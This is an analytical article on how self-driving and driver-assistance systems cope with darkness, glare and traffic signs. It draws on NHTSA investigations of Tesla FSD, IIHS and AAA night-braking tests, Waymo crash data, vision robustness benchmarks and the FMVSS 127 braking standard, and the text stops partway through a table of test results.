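Tesla has repeatedly said that FSD cannot drive the car by itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times, as ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed* reported when the case opened. On this view, the driver is responsible whether or not the car gives a warning. This view has some merit, since drivers can normally tell when the sun is in their eyes or the road is foggy.

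A driver looking through the windscreen can't tell whether the software has lost track of the car ahead. FSD may keep steering smoothly until the moment it needs to brake. NHTSA suspects that some drivers didn't know that conditions had impaired the system, or that they had to avoid the hazard themselves. FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* reports that, in a separate investigation of Tesla, many drivers in accidents said their cars had given no warning before behaving erratically.

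Tesla's publicity also weakens its defence. The July letter includes 15 examples and a question about whether each implies more capability than FSD has. In one, Tesla posted that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, a user asked whether it was all right to text while using FSD, and Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

### What the case shows about the dark

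NHTSA defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle "cannot clear", such as dust in the air or a light source shining into the camera. It says in a footnote to both the 2024 and 2026 letters that headlights may clear darkness, much as wipers may clear rain. In the July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla how far away its system detects objects in clear, well-lit conditions and in fog, smoke and glare, but didn't ask about darkness.

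So the case doesn't measure how FSD performs on dark roads. It could still include some night crashes, because oncoming headlights could count as glare if the camera can't adjust its exposure enough. The two summaries don't give the time of day of the nine crashes.

The case shows that degradation detection on a very large fleet can miss conditions that most people would notice. Darkness could well be harder to judge, because a dark picture, unlike a washed-out one, is normal on every night drive. The headlights may also light the road surface without revealing a person in black. This argument is based on how the methods work, and Tesla's software may handle darkness better or worse than expected.

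We also can't determine from the crashes how often the warnings fail. If FSD warned a driver in good time and the driver slowed down, there was probably no crash for NHTSA to investigate. Nine failures could come from a system that almost always works or from one that rarely does. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a rate without knowing the number of successful warnings and the distance driven in poor visibility.

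### How long a driver needs to take over

Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*. Drivers took a little under 3 seconds on average to take over, but the averages for different situations ranged from less than 1 second to almost 20. Drivers were slower when holding a device or looking away from the road. They were faster when the request came with a sound or vibration than when it was only visual, which is a reason to worry about Tesla's missing chime.

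Drivers who don't feel rushed can take much longer to resume control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take over at 70 mph with no emergency ahead, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. In *"Take Over!"* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues found that drivers given 5 seconds' notice reacted sooner than those given 7, but generally handled the situation worse.

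Many of these experiments let drivers stop watching the road, which FSD does not. An attentive driver should do better than the averages, but one who has come to trust the car may not. The experiments also gave most drivers a clear request to take over, whereas drivers who see a yellow message about degraded vision have to work out what to do.

Suppose a car is travelling at 60 mph towards a stationary obstacle. A driver who takes 2.7 seconds to start braking travels 72 m in that time and another 51 m while stopping. The warning has to come at least 124 m from the obstacle, or 4.6 seconds before the car would reach it. A driver who takes 7 seconds to start braking needs the warning at least 239 m away.

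Average low beams reach a little over 60 m, so on a dark road the car has to warn the driver that its view is poor while the road ahead still seems empty. If it waits until its camera detects something, the driver will have too little time to respond. Drivers may see these early warnings as false alarms, because no obstacle will appear after nearly all of them.

International rules allow more time for cars whose drivers may look away. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive by themselves on motorways but can signal the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least 10 seconds after the signal before it begins to stop by itself. It has to keep driving safely during those 10 seconds, in which it covers 268 m at 60 mph, and it can't be relied on to do so if its only cameras have just failed.

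### When there is no driver to warn

A driverless car has to deal with a poor view by itself, and it can start by slowing down. This makes false alarms less of a problem, because the software can slow slightly at a score of 0.5, slow further at 0.7 and stop at 0.9, whereas a driver who gets three levels of alarm may ignore the first two.

Slowing takes time too. Suppose a car doing 60 mph enters a dark stretch where it can detect a pedestrian only 30 m away. If it brakes hard after a half-second delay, it can stop within that distance only from about 39 mph or less. Slowing gently, at 2 m/s², it takes nearly 5 seconds and 105 m to reach that speed. Until then it is going too fast to stop within the distance it can see, so it needs to detect the change early or have it marked on a map.

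If the view is too poor even for low speeds, the car has to stop. The safest place is usually off the road, but the car needs working sensors to get there. Stopping in the lane relies less on the sensors but creates a stationary obstacle, like those the two Fords with BlueCruise hit at night.

Pulling over can also be the wrong choice if the car's software has misclassified what happened. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m). The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The software was programmed to move the car out of the road after that kind of collision.

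Remote staff can help a stopped car unless too many need help at once. When a power cut in December 2025 put out traffic lights across San Francisco, Waymo's cars could treat the junctions as four-way stops, but some sent staff a request to confirm this first. The requests piled up, and the delays added to the congestion. A bank of fog could cause a similar queue. False alarms also add up across a fleet. At the middle setting in the table, a robotaxi working 16 hours a day would raise about one false alarm a day, and a fleet of 3,000 would raise nearly 3,000.

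A company can avoid some of this by keeping its cars away from conditions they can't handle. It can call them back to the depot when fog is forecast, or set fixed hours, as Tesla does with its 11 pm finish. Fixed hours don't require a car to detect that its vision has degraded, but they don't protect it from low sun or a dust cloud at 5 pm. NHTSA has asked Tesla how its robotaxis cope with poor weather, among other things. Tesla claimed all its answers were confidential, according to InsideEVs.

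## How much crash risk comes from darkness and missed signs?

In 2019, about 3,100 pedestrians in the United States died after the front of a car, van or pickup hit them in the dark. No comparable figure exists for deaths caused by a car missing or misreading a sign, because crash data rarely include what the software read.

The pedestrian figure measures how dangerous the dark is when people are driving. It doesn't show how much less a safety system helps at night, or whether driverless cars do worse than people in the dark. A large American study of driver-assistance systems from a few years ago found no benefit on unlit roads. Waymo's driverless cars are probably safer than human drivers in the dark, but they also use lidar and radar, so their record is weak evidence about cameras alone.

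### Pedestrians after dark

The estimate of 3,100 deaths is based on figures in NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2023), the proposal for the rule requiring pedestrian AEB. It reports 6,272 pedestrian deaths in 2019, 17% of all road deaths, and 76,000 injuries. The front of a light vehicle struck the pedestrian in 65% of the deaths and 67% of the injuries. In these frontal crashes, 77% of the deaths and about half of the injuries happened in the dark.

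That works out to roughly 3,100 deaths and 25,000 injuries in the dark, compared with 900 deaths and 25,000 injuries in the light. A pedestrian hurt in the dark was about three times as likely to die. Higher impact speed is one likely reason, since many unlit roads are fast and drivers don't brake for pedestrians they haven't seen.

Darkness matters less in other kinds of crash. About half of fatal rear-end crashes and about three quarters of rear-end crashes that injured someone happened in daylight.

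Crash risk at night depends on more than visibility. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites a British analysis that found 19.3% more crashes after dark than by day, and lists alcohol, drowsiness and risky driving by young people among the causes. Studies disagree on whether drivers speed up or slow down in the dark. One way to isolate the effect of light is to compare crashes at the same hour just before and just after the clocks change, since traffic at 6 pm, for example, is much the same in both weeks but it is dark in only one of them.

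A driverless car has no driver who could be drunk or drowsy, so it could see worse at night than people do and still crash less often. Driver assistance lacks this advantage because a person still has to supervise it.

### Pedestrian AEB on unlit roads

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS tested whether pedestrian AEB prevents crashes on public roads by comparing pedestrian crash rates for identical car models with and without the system. She used nearly 1,500 police-recorded crashes involving cars from the 2017 to 2020 model years, and adjusted for headlight quality and the driver's age and sex (IIHS, *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark*, 2022).

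Cars with pedestrian AEB had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer that caused an injury. For nearly 650 of the crashes, Cicchino also had details of the lighting, the speed limit and what the car was doing:

| Conditions | Change in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
|---|---|
| Daylight | −32% |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial lighting | −33% |
| Night, no street lighting | No difference |
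| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | −32% |
| Speed limit of 30 to 35 mph | −34% |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | No reduction |
| Car turning | No reduction |

Street lighting seems to have let the systems work as well at night as in daylight, which supports lighting crossings. But roads without street lights also tend to have higher speed limits, and the systems didn't help on fast roads either, so these results don't separate the effects of darkness and speed on unlit roads.

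The finding of "no difference" is also less precise than it sounds. Suppose that 80 of the 650 crashes happened on unlit roads, 40 in cars with the system and 40 in cars without it, and that both groups had driven equally far. Allowing for chance, that even split is just consistent with a system that prevents about a third of such crashes. The result is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

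The 27% figure probably overstates the share of deaths the systems prevented, because so many pedestrians die in the dark. As a rough illustration, suppose that of 100 pedestrian deaths, 25 happen in daylight and 75 at night, with half of the night deaths on unlit roads. If the reductions in the table applied equally to fatal crashes, pedestrian AEB would prevent 8 deaths in daylight, 12 on lit roads at night and none on unlit roads at night, or 20 in all. The number could well be lower, because fatal crashes tend to happen at higher speeds.

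The systems in the study are now old. David Aylor, who manages active safety testing at IIHS, said at the time that the systems that did better on its test track were too new to be included. Newer systems do much better in night tests, so the finding of "no difference" may not hold for a 2026 car. Cicchino's comparison is also getting harder to repeat, because few new cars lack pedestrian AEB. Nearly nine in ten of the 2021 models that IIHS tested already offered it. Later studies will have to compare models that do well in night tests with models that do badly.

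### The dawn and dusk study

The most quoted evidence that automated cars do worse than people in poor light comes from *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024). The study estimated that the odds of a crash were 5.25 times higher for automated cars than for human drivers at dawn or dusk, and 1.98 times higher while turning. The Otago Daily Times article *Autonomous cars are safer in some conditions* reported that automated cars "seem to be more prone to accidents" in those situations.

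A matched odds ratio doesn't measure how often cars crash, though. In the simplest version, researchers pair each automated car's crash with a human driver's crash that resembles it in other ways, such as the weather and the type of road. They ignore pairs in which both crashes happened at dusk, or neither did. The odds ratio is then

OR = b / c

where b is the number of pairs in which only the automated car crashed at dusk, and c is the number in which only the human did. If b is 21 and c is 4, the ratio is 5.25.

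Every car in such a study has crashed, and the ratio only compares when the crashes happened. The number of crashes at dusk depends on the risk per mile and also on how many miles the cars drive then. Roughly,

OR = (r₁ / r₂) × (m₁ / m₂)

Here r is the crash rate at dusk divided by the rate at other times, and m is the miles driven at dusk divided by the miles driven at other times. The subscript 1 stands for automated cars and 2 for people. If m is twice as large for a test fleet as for ordinary drivers, the odds ratio doubles even though dusk is no more dangerous for the fleet.

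In the study, the odds of a crash in rain were only about a third as high for automated cars as for human drivers. Automated cars may handle rain very well, but companies may also have kept their test cars off wet roads. The odds ratio doesn't show whether the difference comes from how well the cars drive in rain or how often they were driven in it, and the same problem applies to dusk.

The study's supplement lists 548 crashes of automated driving systems, of which 14 (2.55%) happened at dawn or dusk. For human drivers, the share was 4.89% of 35,133 crashes, or about 1,700. The odds that a crash happened at dawn or dusk were therefore about half as high for automated cars as for human drivers before matching, but more than five times as high after matching.

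Matching changed the ratio tenfold and reversed its direction, so the result depends heavily on which human crashes served as matches. Some change can be legitimate, for example if automated cars crashed mostly on streets where people rarely crash at dusk. With only 14 automated crashes at dawn or dusk, chance alone would also leave a range of about 3 to 9 around the 5.25, no matter how many human crashes they were compared with.

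The study's supplement marks only the 548 crashes of automated driving systems for the matched comparison, though the full set of 2,100 crashes also includes driver assistance. Critics also commonly say the study mixed the two, and heise online's *Study* describes data from both. Mixing them in the comparison would have mattered a great deal, because by subtraction about 6.5% of the driver-assistance crashes happened on unlit roads at night, against 0.4% for automated driving systems and 0.9% for human drivers. The higher share is probably because people often use driver assistance on motorways. The 0.4% is two crashes, which is too few to draw any useful conclusion about driverless cars on unlit roads.

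Differences in reporting are a more serious problem. Abdel-Aty and Ding list 150 automated-car crashes in California in 2022 over about 6 million miles, or 25 per million miles. They list 187,211 human crashes in the state in 2019 over 351 billion miles, or 0.53 per million. (The supplement prints this rate as 0.05, but its own counts give 0.53.) Much of this 47-fold gap in crash rates must come from what each count includes. California made companies report any damage at all, while the human total covers only crashes that injured or killed someone. If minor scrapes happen at different times of day from serious crashes, comparing the two groups by light will also be misleading.

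The automated cars were also changing quickly. In California, their systems disengaged about 33 times per 1,000 miles in 2018 and 0.4 times in 2022. According to the supplement, a direct comparison between automated and human crashes is "still not viable" because the two groups differ so much in exposure and number of vehicles. The 5.25 figure is a reason to collect better data on dusk, but it isn't good evidence that today's driverless cars are worse than human drivers at dusk.

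### Waymo by day and by night

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, provides the best independent evidence on driverless cars. It covers July 2021 to December 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They had 64 crashes serious enough to compare with police-reported crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

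To make the counts comparable, the researchers read the description of every incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Of 736 real crashes on public roads, across all companies, they kept 159. They included doubtful cases, which makes Waymo look worse in the comparison. Underreporting by people has the same effect, since about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In Waymo's favour, 31 of its 64 cars were empty, which left fewer people to injure, and the human figures covered wider areas than Waymo served.

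Teoh and his colleagues did break the crashes down by light. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 26 happened in the dark, or 41%, compared with 27% for human drivers. That looks like a weakness at night, but they warn against reading it that way because they had no figures for the miles driven in the dark. The meaning of those 26 crashes depends entirely on that missing number:

| Share of Waymo's miles driven in the dark | Crashes per million miles in the dark | Crashes per million miles in the light |
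|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6 | 0.95 |
| 41% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 60% | 0.87 | 1.9 |

The same 64 crashes could mean that Waymo's cars are nearly three times as likely to crash in the dark as in the light, or less than half as likely, depending on how much of their driving is in the dark. A taxi service probably does more of its driving in the evening than ordinary drivers do, which might be enough to explain the 41%.

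The comparison with people is less sensitive to the missing figure for Waymo's mileage in the dark. If people do a quarter of their driving in the dark, their crash rate in the dark is about 4.3 per million miles. Waymo's 26 crashes in the dark would give the same rate if its cars had driven only 6 million of their 50 million miles, or 12%, in the dark. Allowing for chance raises that share to about 18%. A robotaxi service that runs through the evening and night very likely drives more than that in the dark, so Waymo's cars were probably safer than people at night, at least in these cities and for crashes of all kinds.

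Most of these crashes are weak evidence about Waymo's vision, though. A crash in the dark counts even if a drunk driver runs into the back of a waiting robotaxi. Waymo's cars were stationary in 28 of the 64, and the researchers judged that Waymo was or might have been the main contributor in only 10.

There is too little data to judge the risk to pedestrians, even with day and night combined. Waymo had one pedestrian crash serious enough to count, compared with about four expected at the human rate. That result is consistent with a crash rate anywhere from 97% below the human rate to 69% above it. No Waymo crash in the study killed anyone, but only about one fatal crash would be expected over the same distance at the human rate.

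Nor can the study check the result for dawn and dusk, because it groups both with daylight.

Waymo's own comparisons cover more miles. But its figure of 94% fewer serious-injury crashes over 220 million miles combines all light conditions, as does the similar figure in eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, so a very good daytime record could hide a weakness at night.

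There is no equivalent record for a camera-only system. IIHS notes that other robotaxi companies don't publish the mileage needed to work out a crash rate. Tesla publishes safety comparisons for its driver assistance, but Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, wrote to NHTSA that they appear to be "misleading and incomplete". The nine poor-visibility crashes in NHTSA's investigation of Tesla also can't be converted into a crash rate without mileage.

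### Crashes at signs

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that broke traffic laws while using FSD, the company's driver-assistance system. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.9 million cars and lists 58 incidents. They include 14 crashes, which injured 23 people and killed nobody.

The reports mostly describe two kinds of mistake. In one, the car drove through a red light. NHTSA had 18 complaints of this or similar behaviour at red lights, and six crash reports from Tesla. In the other, the car entered oncoming lanes or tried to turn the wrong way into a road despite wrong-way signs. NHTSA had 18 complaints and two crash reports of this kind. A smaller group of cars went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight.

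NHTSA doesn't mention a sign hidden by leaves, snow or dirt in any of these cases. Some of the cars at red lights had stopped completely before driving on, which suggests they had detected the light, or at least the junction. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. A failure that repeats at one junction probably has more to do with the junction's layout, its signals or the car's map of it than with passing conditions such as glare.

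By December, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports, and it asked Tesla for the details needed to identify the causes. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asks how the system classified the signals, signs and lane markings in each crash, whether it classified them correctly, and whether they conflicted with the system's map. NHTSA also asks how many miles the cars drove with FSD engaged. With honest and complete answers, NHTSA could separate signs the car never detected from signs it misread and signs it read but disobeyed.

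A car that runs a stop sign hasn't necessarily failed to read it. Electrek's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* reports that Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars in 2022 because FSD was rolling through stop signs.

The crash in that article's title shows how little an outsider can learn from a federal report. On 6 July 2025, in New Jersey's Buena Vista Township, a Model 3 from 2019 drove past a stop sign without stopping and struck a Honda Civic that was turning left. The Civic's 82-year-old driver died. The crash happened shortly before 7 pm, when it was still light. Tesla told NHTSA that driver assistance had been engaged, but blacked out the description of the crash and the software version. Electrek thinks the system was probably FSD, because Tesla's basic Autopilot doesn't respond to stop signs. The report lists the Tesla's speed before the crash as 4 mph, which would fit a rolling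 stop but seems too slow for a fatal impact. The car may have missed the sign, or read it and rolled through, or been running software not designed to stop at signs. The driver may also have pressed the accelerator.

Other investigations haven't established that a covered or misread sign caused a crash. The NTSB's reports cover an Uber crash involving a pedestrian and Ford crashes involving stationary cars. Waymo cars have driven past signs for closed roads, but nobody has shown that the cars failed to detect the signs.

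Crash records aren't designed to reveal crashes caused by hidden or misread signs, so finding none isn't strong evidence that they are rare. Abdel-Aty and Ding's variables include the weather, road surface, lighting and roadworks, but not whether a sign was hidden or what the software read. If a car reads a 30 sign as an 80, its driver lets it speed up and it crashes, the police will probably record a speeding driver.

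Judging by these figures, poor detection in the dark is a more urgent problem than missed signs. Thousands of pedestrians die in the dark each year in one country, and better detection could prevent some of those deaths. The harm from missed signs hasn't been measured, and a missed sign would usually cause a crash only if something else also failed, such as a driver not noticing the wrong speed.

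### Miles, hours and signs

American companies have to report certain crashes if the automation was in use within 30 seconds of impact, but they don't have to report how far their cars drive. In a comment to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked for monthly mileage by location from every company. It also asked for a single record for each crash, a ban on blacking out whole descriptions, and a note of which system was driving just before impact.

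Those changes would make overall crash rates much easier to calculate, but they wouldn't show how much risk darkness adds, because monthly mileage totals combine day and night driving. Companies would also have to report miles by hour or by the height of the sun, and separately for lit and unlit roads. This should be easy, since the cars log where they are and when. Researchers would need the same breakdown for human drivers on the same roads, perhaps from insurers that track driving.

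Measuring whether driverless cars hit fewer pedestrians in the dark would take a lot of driving, but the distance is now feasible. In the areas Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers had about 0.084 pedestrian crashes per million miles. If half of those happened in the dark, during a quarter of the driving, the rate in the dark would be about 0.17 per million miles. To have a good chance of detecting that a driverless fleet had halved that rate, researchers would need about 200 million miles of driving in the dark, nearly as many as the 220 million Waymo has driven at all hours. A similar calculation for all fatal crashes, day and night, gives about 1.5 billion miles.

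More miles of driving won't reveal how much crash risk comes from missed signs unless someone also records the signs. After a crash at a junction, in roadworks or where the speed limit changes, an investigator would have to photograph the sign from the car's approach, note anything covering it, and obtain both the camera's reading and the limit stored in the map. NHTSA has instead simplified the federal reporting form by removing fields it didn't consider critical to safety. A few extra questions about this small group of crashes would add little work and would show for the first time how often covered signs contribute to them.

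## What must a test show before a car is sold?

Crash records can take years to show how safe a car is, so carmakers and regulators also test cars before they go on sale. Tests on altered pictures can cover thousands of conditions, but they don't test the brakes and rarely reproduce real darkness. Track tests use a real car on a dark road, but only in a few conditions. For example, a car that stops for a dummy in black may not slow down for a person in reflective clothing.

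In the European Union, an authority has to approve a new model before anyone can sell it. In the United States, makers certify their own cars, and NHTSA buys some afterwards to check. The American standard for emergency braking in the dark applies from September 2029, but NHTSA has proposed waiting until 2031. Emergency braking is driver assistance, and automated driving systems have no equivalent federal vision test.

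### Spoiling clear pictures

The cheapest test takes labelled pictures, adds noise, blur or fog, and counts the extra mistakes a network makes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) set the usual pattern in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They damaged photographs in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. For each kind of damage, they compared a network's error rates with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

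CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

Here E₁ to E₅ are the network's error rates at the five levels, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 kinds of damage:

mCE = (CE₁ + CE₂ + … + CE₁₅) / 15

If a network mislabels 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of the blurred pictures, and AlexNet mislabels 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%, the network's CE for blur is 200/400, or 50%. A lower CE is better. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest kinds of damage from dominating the average.

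The average can still hide a weakness that matters at night. A network with a CE of 50% on 14 kinds of damage and 125% on shot noise has an mCE of 55%, which looks fine, even though it handles the random noise of a dim image worse than AlexNet does.

None of the 15 kinds is darkness, and the one called "brightness" only makes pictures brighter. Some later benchmarks darken their pictures, but scaling down the pixel values alone imitates night poorly. Dividing a daylight pixel's value by 400 also divides its noise by 400, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays at about 100. A real night pixel that dark has a ratio of about 4.

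These tests are good at exposing fragile networks. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis and colleagues (2019) tested detectors on images with the same kinds of damage, including street scenes. The detectors kept only 30% to 60% of their normal scores. A network that does badly on these tests isn't ready for a car, but one that does well may still fail at night.

### Demanding the same answer by day and by night

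Another test, called metamorphic testing, needs no new labels. Engineers change a picture in a way that shouldn't affect the right answer, then check whether the network's answer changes. If the network finds a pedestrian in a daytime picture but misses them in a night version of the same scene, at least one of the two answers is wrong.

*DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2018) used it on three networks that steer a car from camera images. The researchers changed brightness and contrast and added blur, rain and fog. Small changes in steering are harmless, so they allowed some error:

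(h − s)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here h is the human driver's steering angle, s is the network's angle for the altered picture, and MSE is the network's average squared error on the original pictures. The tester chooses λ. If the network is typically off by 3 degrees, MSE is 9. With λ set to 5, the test flags any altered picture that puts the steering more than 6.7 degrees off. DeepTest found thousands of such errors.

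Comparing a network's answers on day and night versions of the same scene misses any mistake it makes in both. A network that overlooks a pedestrian by day and by night passes, because its answers agree. The test can also count a correct answer as a mistake if the image generator has erased a pedestrian or redrawn a digit. Real pairs of pictures, like those in DarkDriving, avoid this second problem but take far more work to collect.

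Engineers also have to choose which of the car's outputs should stay the same when the light changes. The list of pedestrians and signs the car detects shouldn't depend on the light, but its speed often should. For example, a car may be right to drive at 60 mph on a clear afternoon and at 40 mph on the same road at night.

### Simulated nights

In a simulation, unlike in a test on single pictures, the car's decisions change what it sees next. Simulation can also cover far more conditions than a track. Suppose engineers want to test every combination of 10 speeds, 6 pedestrian outfits, 5 levels of street lighting, 2 headlight settings and 3 walking directions, which makes 1,800 combinations. At 40 runs a night, a track team would need 225 nights to test each combination five times. A simulator can do these runs on many computers at once.

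The result of a simulated test depends on how well the simulator imitates light and sensors. Reflective strips send headlight beams back towards the car, so they look far brighter to the camera than white cloth does. A simulator that treats them as white paint makes them too dim. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash had a similar weakness because it assumed ideal sensors.

Engineers can check a simulator by repeating some of its scenes on a track. If the simulated car detects a dummy at 50 m and the real car detects it only at 35 m, the simulator makes detection in the dark too easy. Even if the results match in 50 scenes with dummies in black clothing, the simulator could still be wrong about reflective clothing.

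### Looking for triggering conditions

All these tests require someone to think of the condition first. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, organises that search. It covers dangers that arise when every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. (A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers broken parts and software faults.)

Engineers start with a weakness, such as a camera that loses dark detail when part of the scene is very bright. They then look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn the weakness into dangerous behaviour, for example an oncoming car beside a pedestrian in black. They can improve the camera, slow the car or exclude certain roads, and then test whether the change worked.

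The standard distinguishes dangerous scenarios that engineers know about from those they haven't found yet. The aim is to shrink both groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers can test the known scenarios directly. To find the others, they have to drive many miles, vary simulations at random and study failures.

Engineers can also estimate how often failures will have new causes. Suppose a test fleet records 400 failed detections and the engineers work out the cause of each. If 20 of the causes appear only once, about 20 in 400, or 5%, of future failures will probably have a cause that isn't on the list yet. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. It holds only if the test driving resembles the driving customers will do, so an estimate from a fleet tested in Arizona will be too low for customers who drive in snow.

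Under ISO 21448, each company chooses how much risk is acceptable and has to justify its choice, because the standard doesn't set one pass mark for every car. The analysis can therefore be very thorough or little more than paperwork, and buyers can't easily tell which.

### Reflective clothing on the test track

In January 2025, Kidd and Spivey tested three small SUVs on a track and found a triggering condition that few people would have expected. The SUVs approached a dummy on a crossing with no street lighting, with 10 lux, or with the recommended 20 lux. The dummy wore one of four outfits: all black, white, a reflective jacket over black trousers, or black clothing with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, in a pattern much like that on road workers' clothing.

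IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed from 25 mph, where 100% means that the car stopped in time. The cars used low beams in every row but the last:

| Outfit | Street lighting | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | None | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 31% | 100% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 84% | 100% |
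| Reflective jacket | None | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 0% | 58% | 100% |
| | 20 lux | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips | None | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| | 20 lux | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| White | None | 0% | 38% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 95% | 33% | 100% |
| | 20 lux | 62% | 32% | 100% |
| Black, high beams | None | 40% | 68% | 100% |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda in 88%. Neither car slowed for the dummy in reflective strips at any light level. The Subaru avoided the dummy in every run but one.

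Moving strips on the limbs help human drivers recognise a walking person quickly, but they had the opposite effect on two of the cars. The reason isn't clear, but the strips may be so bright that the rest of the body disappears from the picture, leaving a few moving bars, and the detectors' training data may have included few people who looked like that.

The Subaru relied on two forward cameras, which can measure distance by comparing their views, while the Honda and Mazda each combined one camera with radar. The Subaru's result gives some support to the view that good cameras can be enough without radar, at least at 25 mph. It doesn't show that two cameras are always better, because the cars' software differed too.

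Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The Honda slowed by 95% for the white outfit at 10 lux but only 62% at 20 lux, and more light shouldn't make a white figure harder to see. The hit rates match 21 and 22 hits in 25 runs, which would mean about two runs for each combination. The zeros for reflective strips are more convincing because they occurred at every light level in both cars.

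AAA then tested four models from 2024 and 2025 with the fluorescent, reflective clothing that road workers wear. In daylight the clothing didn't worsen detection and sometimes improved it. At night the effect varied by car, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. So the problem extended beyond two cars from 2023 and one pattern of strips.

IIHS had earlier rated the Honda's night braking "advanced", its second-highest rating, and the Subaru's "superior", its highest. It hadn't rated the Mazda's night braking. The dummy in those rating tests wore a black shirt and blue trousers.

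The ratings are informative. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* found that systems rated superior warned and braked earlier than those with lower ratings. But with its low beams on, the Honda didn't slow for a dummy in black clothes similar to those used in the rating test. A rating that combines several scenarios and both headlight settings can hide a complete failure in one of them. It also doesn't show how the car responds to clothes that the testers never used.

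Carmakers have good reason to tune their cars to a published test, because buyers look at the scores. IIHS could reduce this by choosing some of the test dummies' outfits and the light levels at random each year and announcing them only after the tests.

### What five clean runs prove

A car that avoids the dummy five times out of five could still fail nearly half the time. If a car's true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with n clean runs, at 95% confidence, is

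p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five runs this gives 45%, because a car that hit the dummy in 45% of runs would have a 5% chance of completing five runs without hitting it.

| Clean runs in a row | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Five clean runs don't mean that a car probably fails 45% of the time. Engineers also know how the system works and how it did at nearby speeds. A car that stopped with 5 m to spare in all five runs is less likely to fail the sixth than one that stopped with 10 cm to spare each time. Testers should therefore publish the remaining gap as well as whether the car passed.

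Even 299 clean runs would apply to only one car, one outfit and one level of light. A team would need more than half a million runs to show a failure rate below 1% for each of the 1,800 combinations above. Track tests therefore can't establish that a car is safe at night, but they can catch bad systems and check whether a simulator's predictions hold in a few important cases.

### The fight over FMVSS 127

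IIHS's *Petition for Rulemaking* (March 2022) asked NHTSA to require automatic braking that responds to pedestrians in all light conditions, partly because existing systems had shown no measurable benefit on unlit roads. Congress had already ordered a standard for automatic braking, which NHTSA issued in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127.

The car must not touch the dummy. In the dark, the dummy crosses the road, stands in it or walks along it, and each case is tested with low beams and with high beams. The car's highest test speeds are 60 km/h (37 mph) when the dummy crosses, 55 km/h (34 mph) when it stands and 65 km/h (40 mph) when it walks along the road. Those speeds matter because more than 80% of American pedestrian deaths from 2018 to 2022 happened on roads with limits of 35 mph or more, according to Streetsblog USA (2025). AAA tested at only 25 mph, as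 did Kidd and Spivey.

Before it issued the rule, NHTSA tried the tests on six models. These are the highest speeds, in km/h, at which each car avoided the dummy in the dark, first on low beams and then on high beams:

| Model | Crossing (limit 60) | Standing (limit 55) | Walking along the road (limit 65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Pathfinder | 60 / 60 | 20 / 55 | none / none |
| Hyundai Ioniq 5 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 55 | 60 / 60 |
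| Toyota Corolla Hybrid | 60 / 60 | 55 / 55 | 65 / 65 |
| BMW iX | 60 / 60 | 55 / 55 | 40 / 65 |
| Ford F-150 Lightning | 50 / 60 | 30 / 55 | 40 / 65 |
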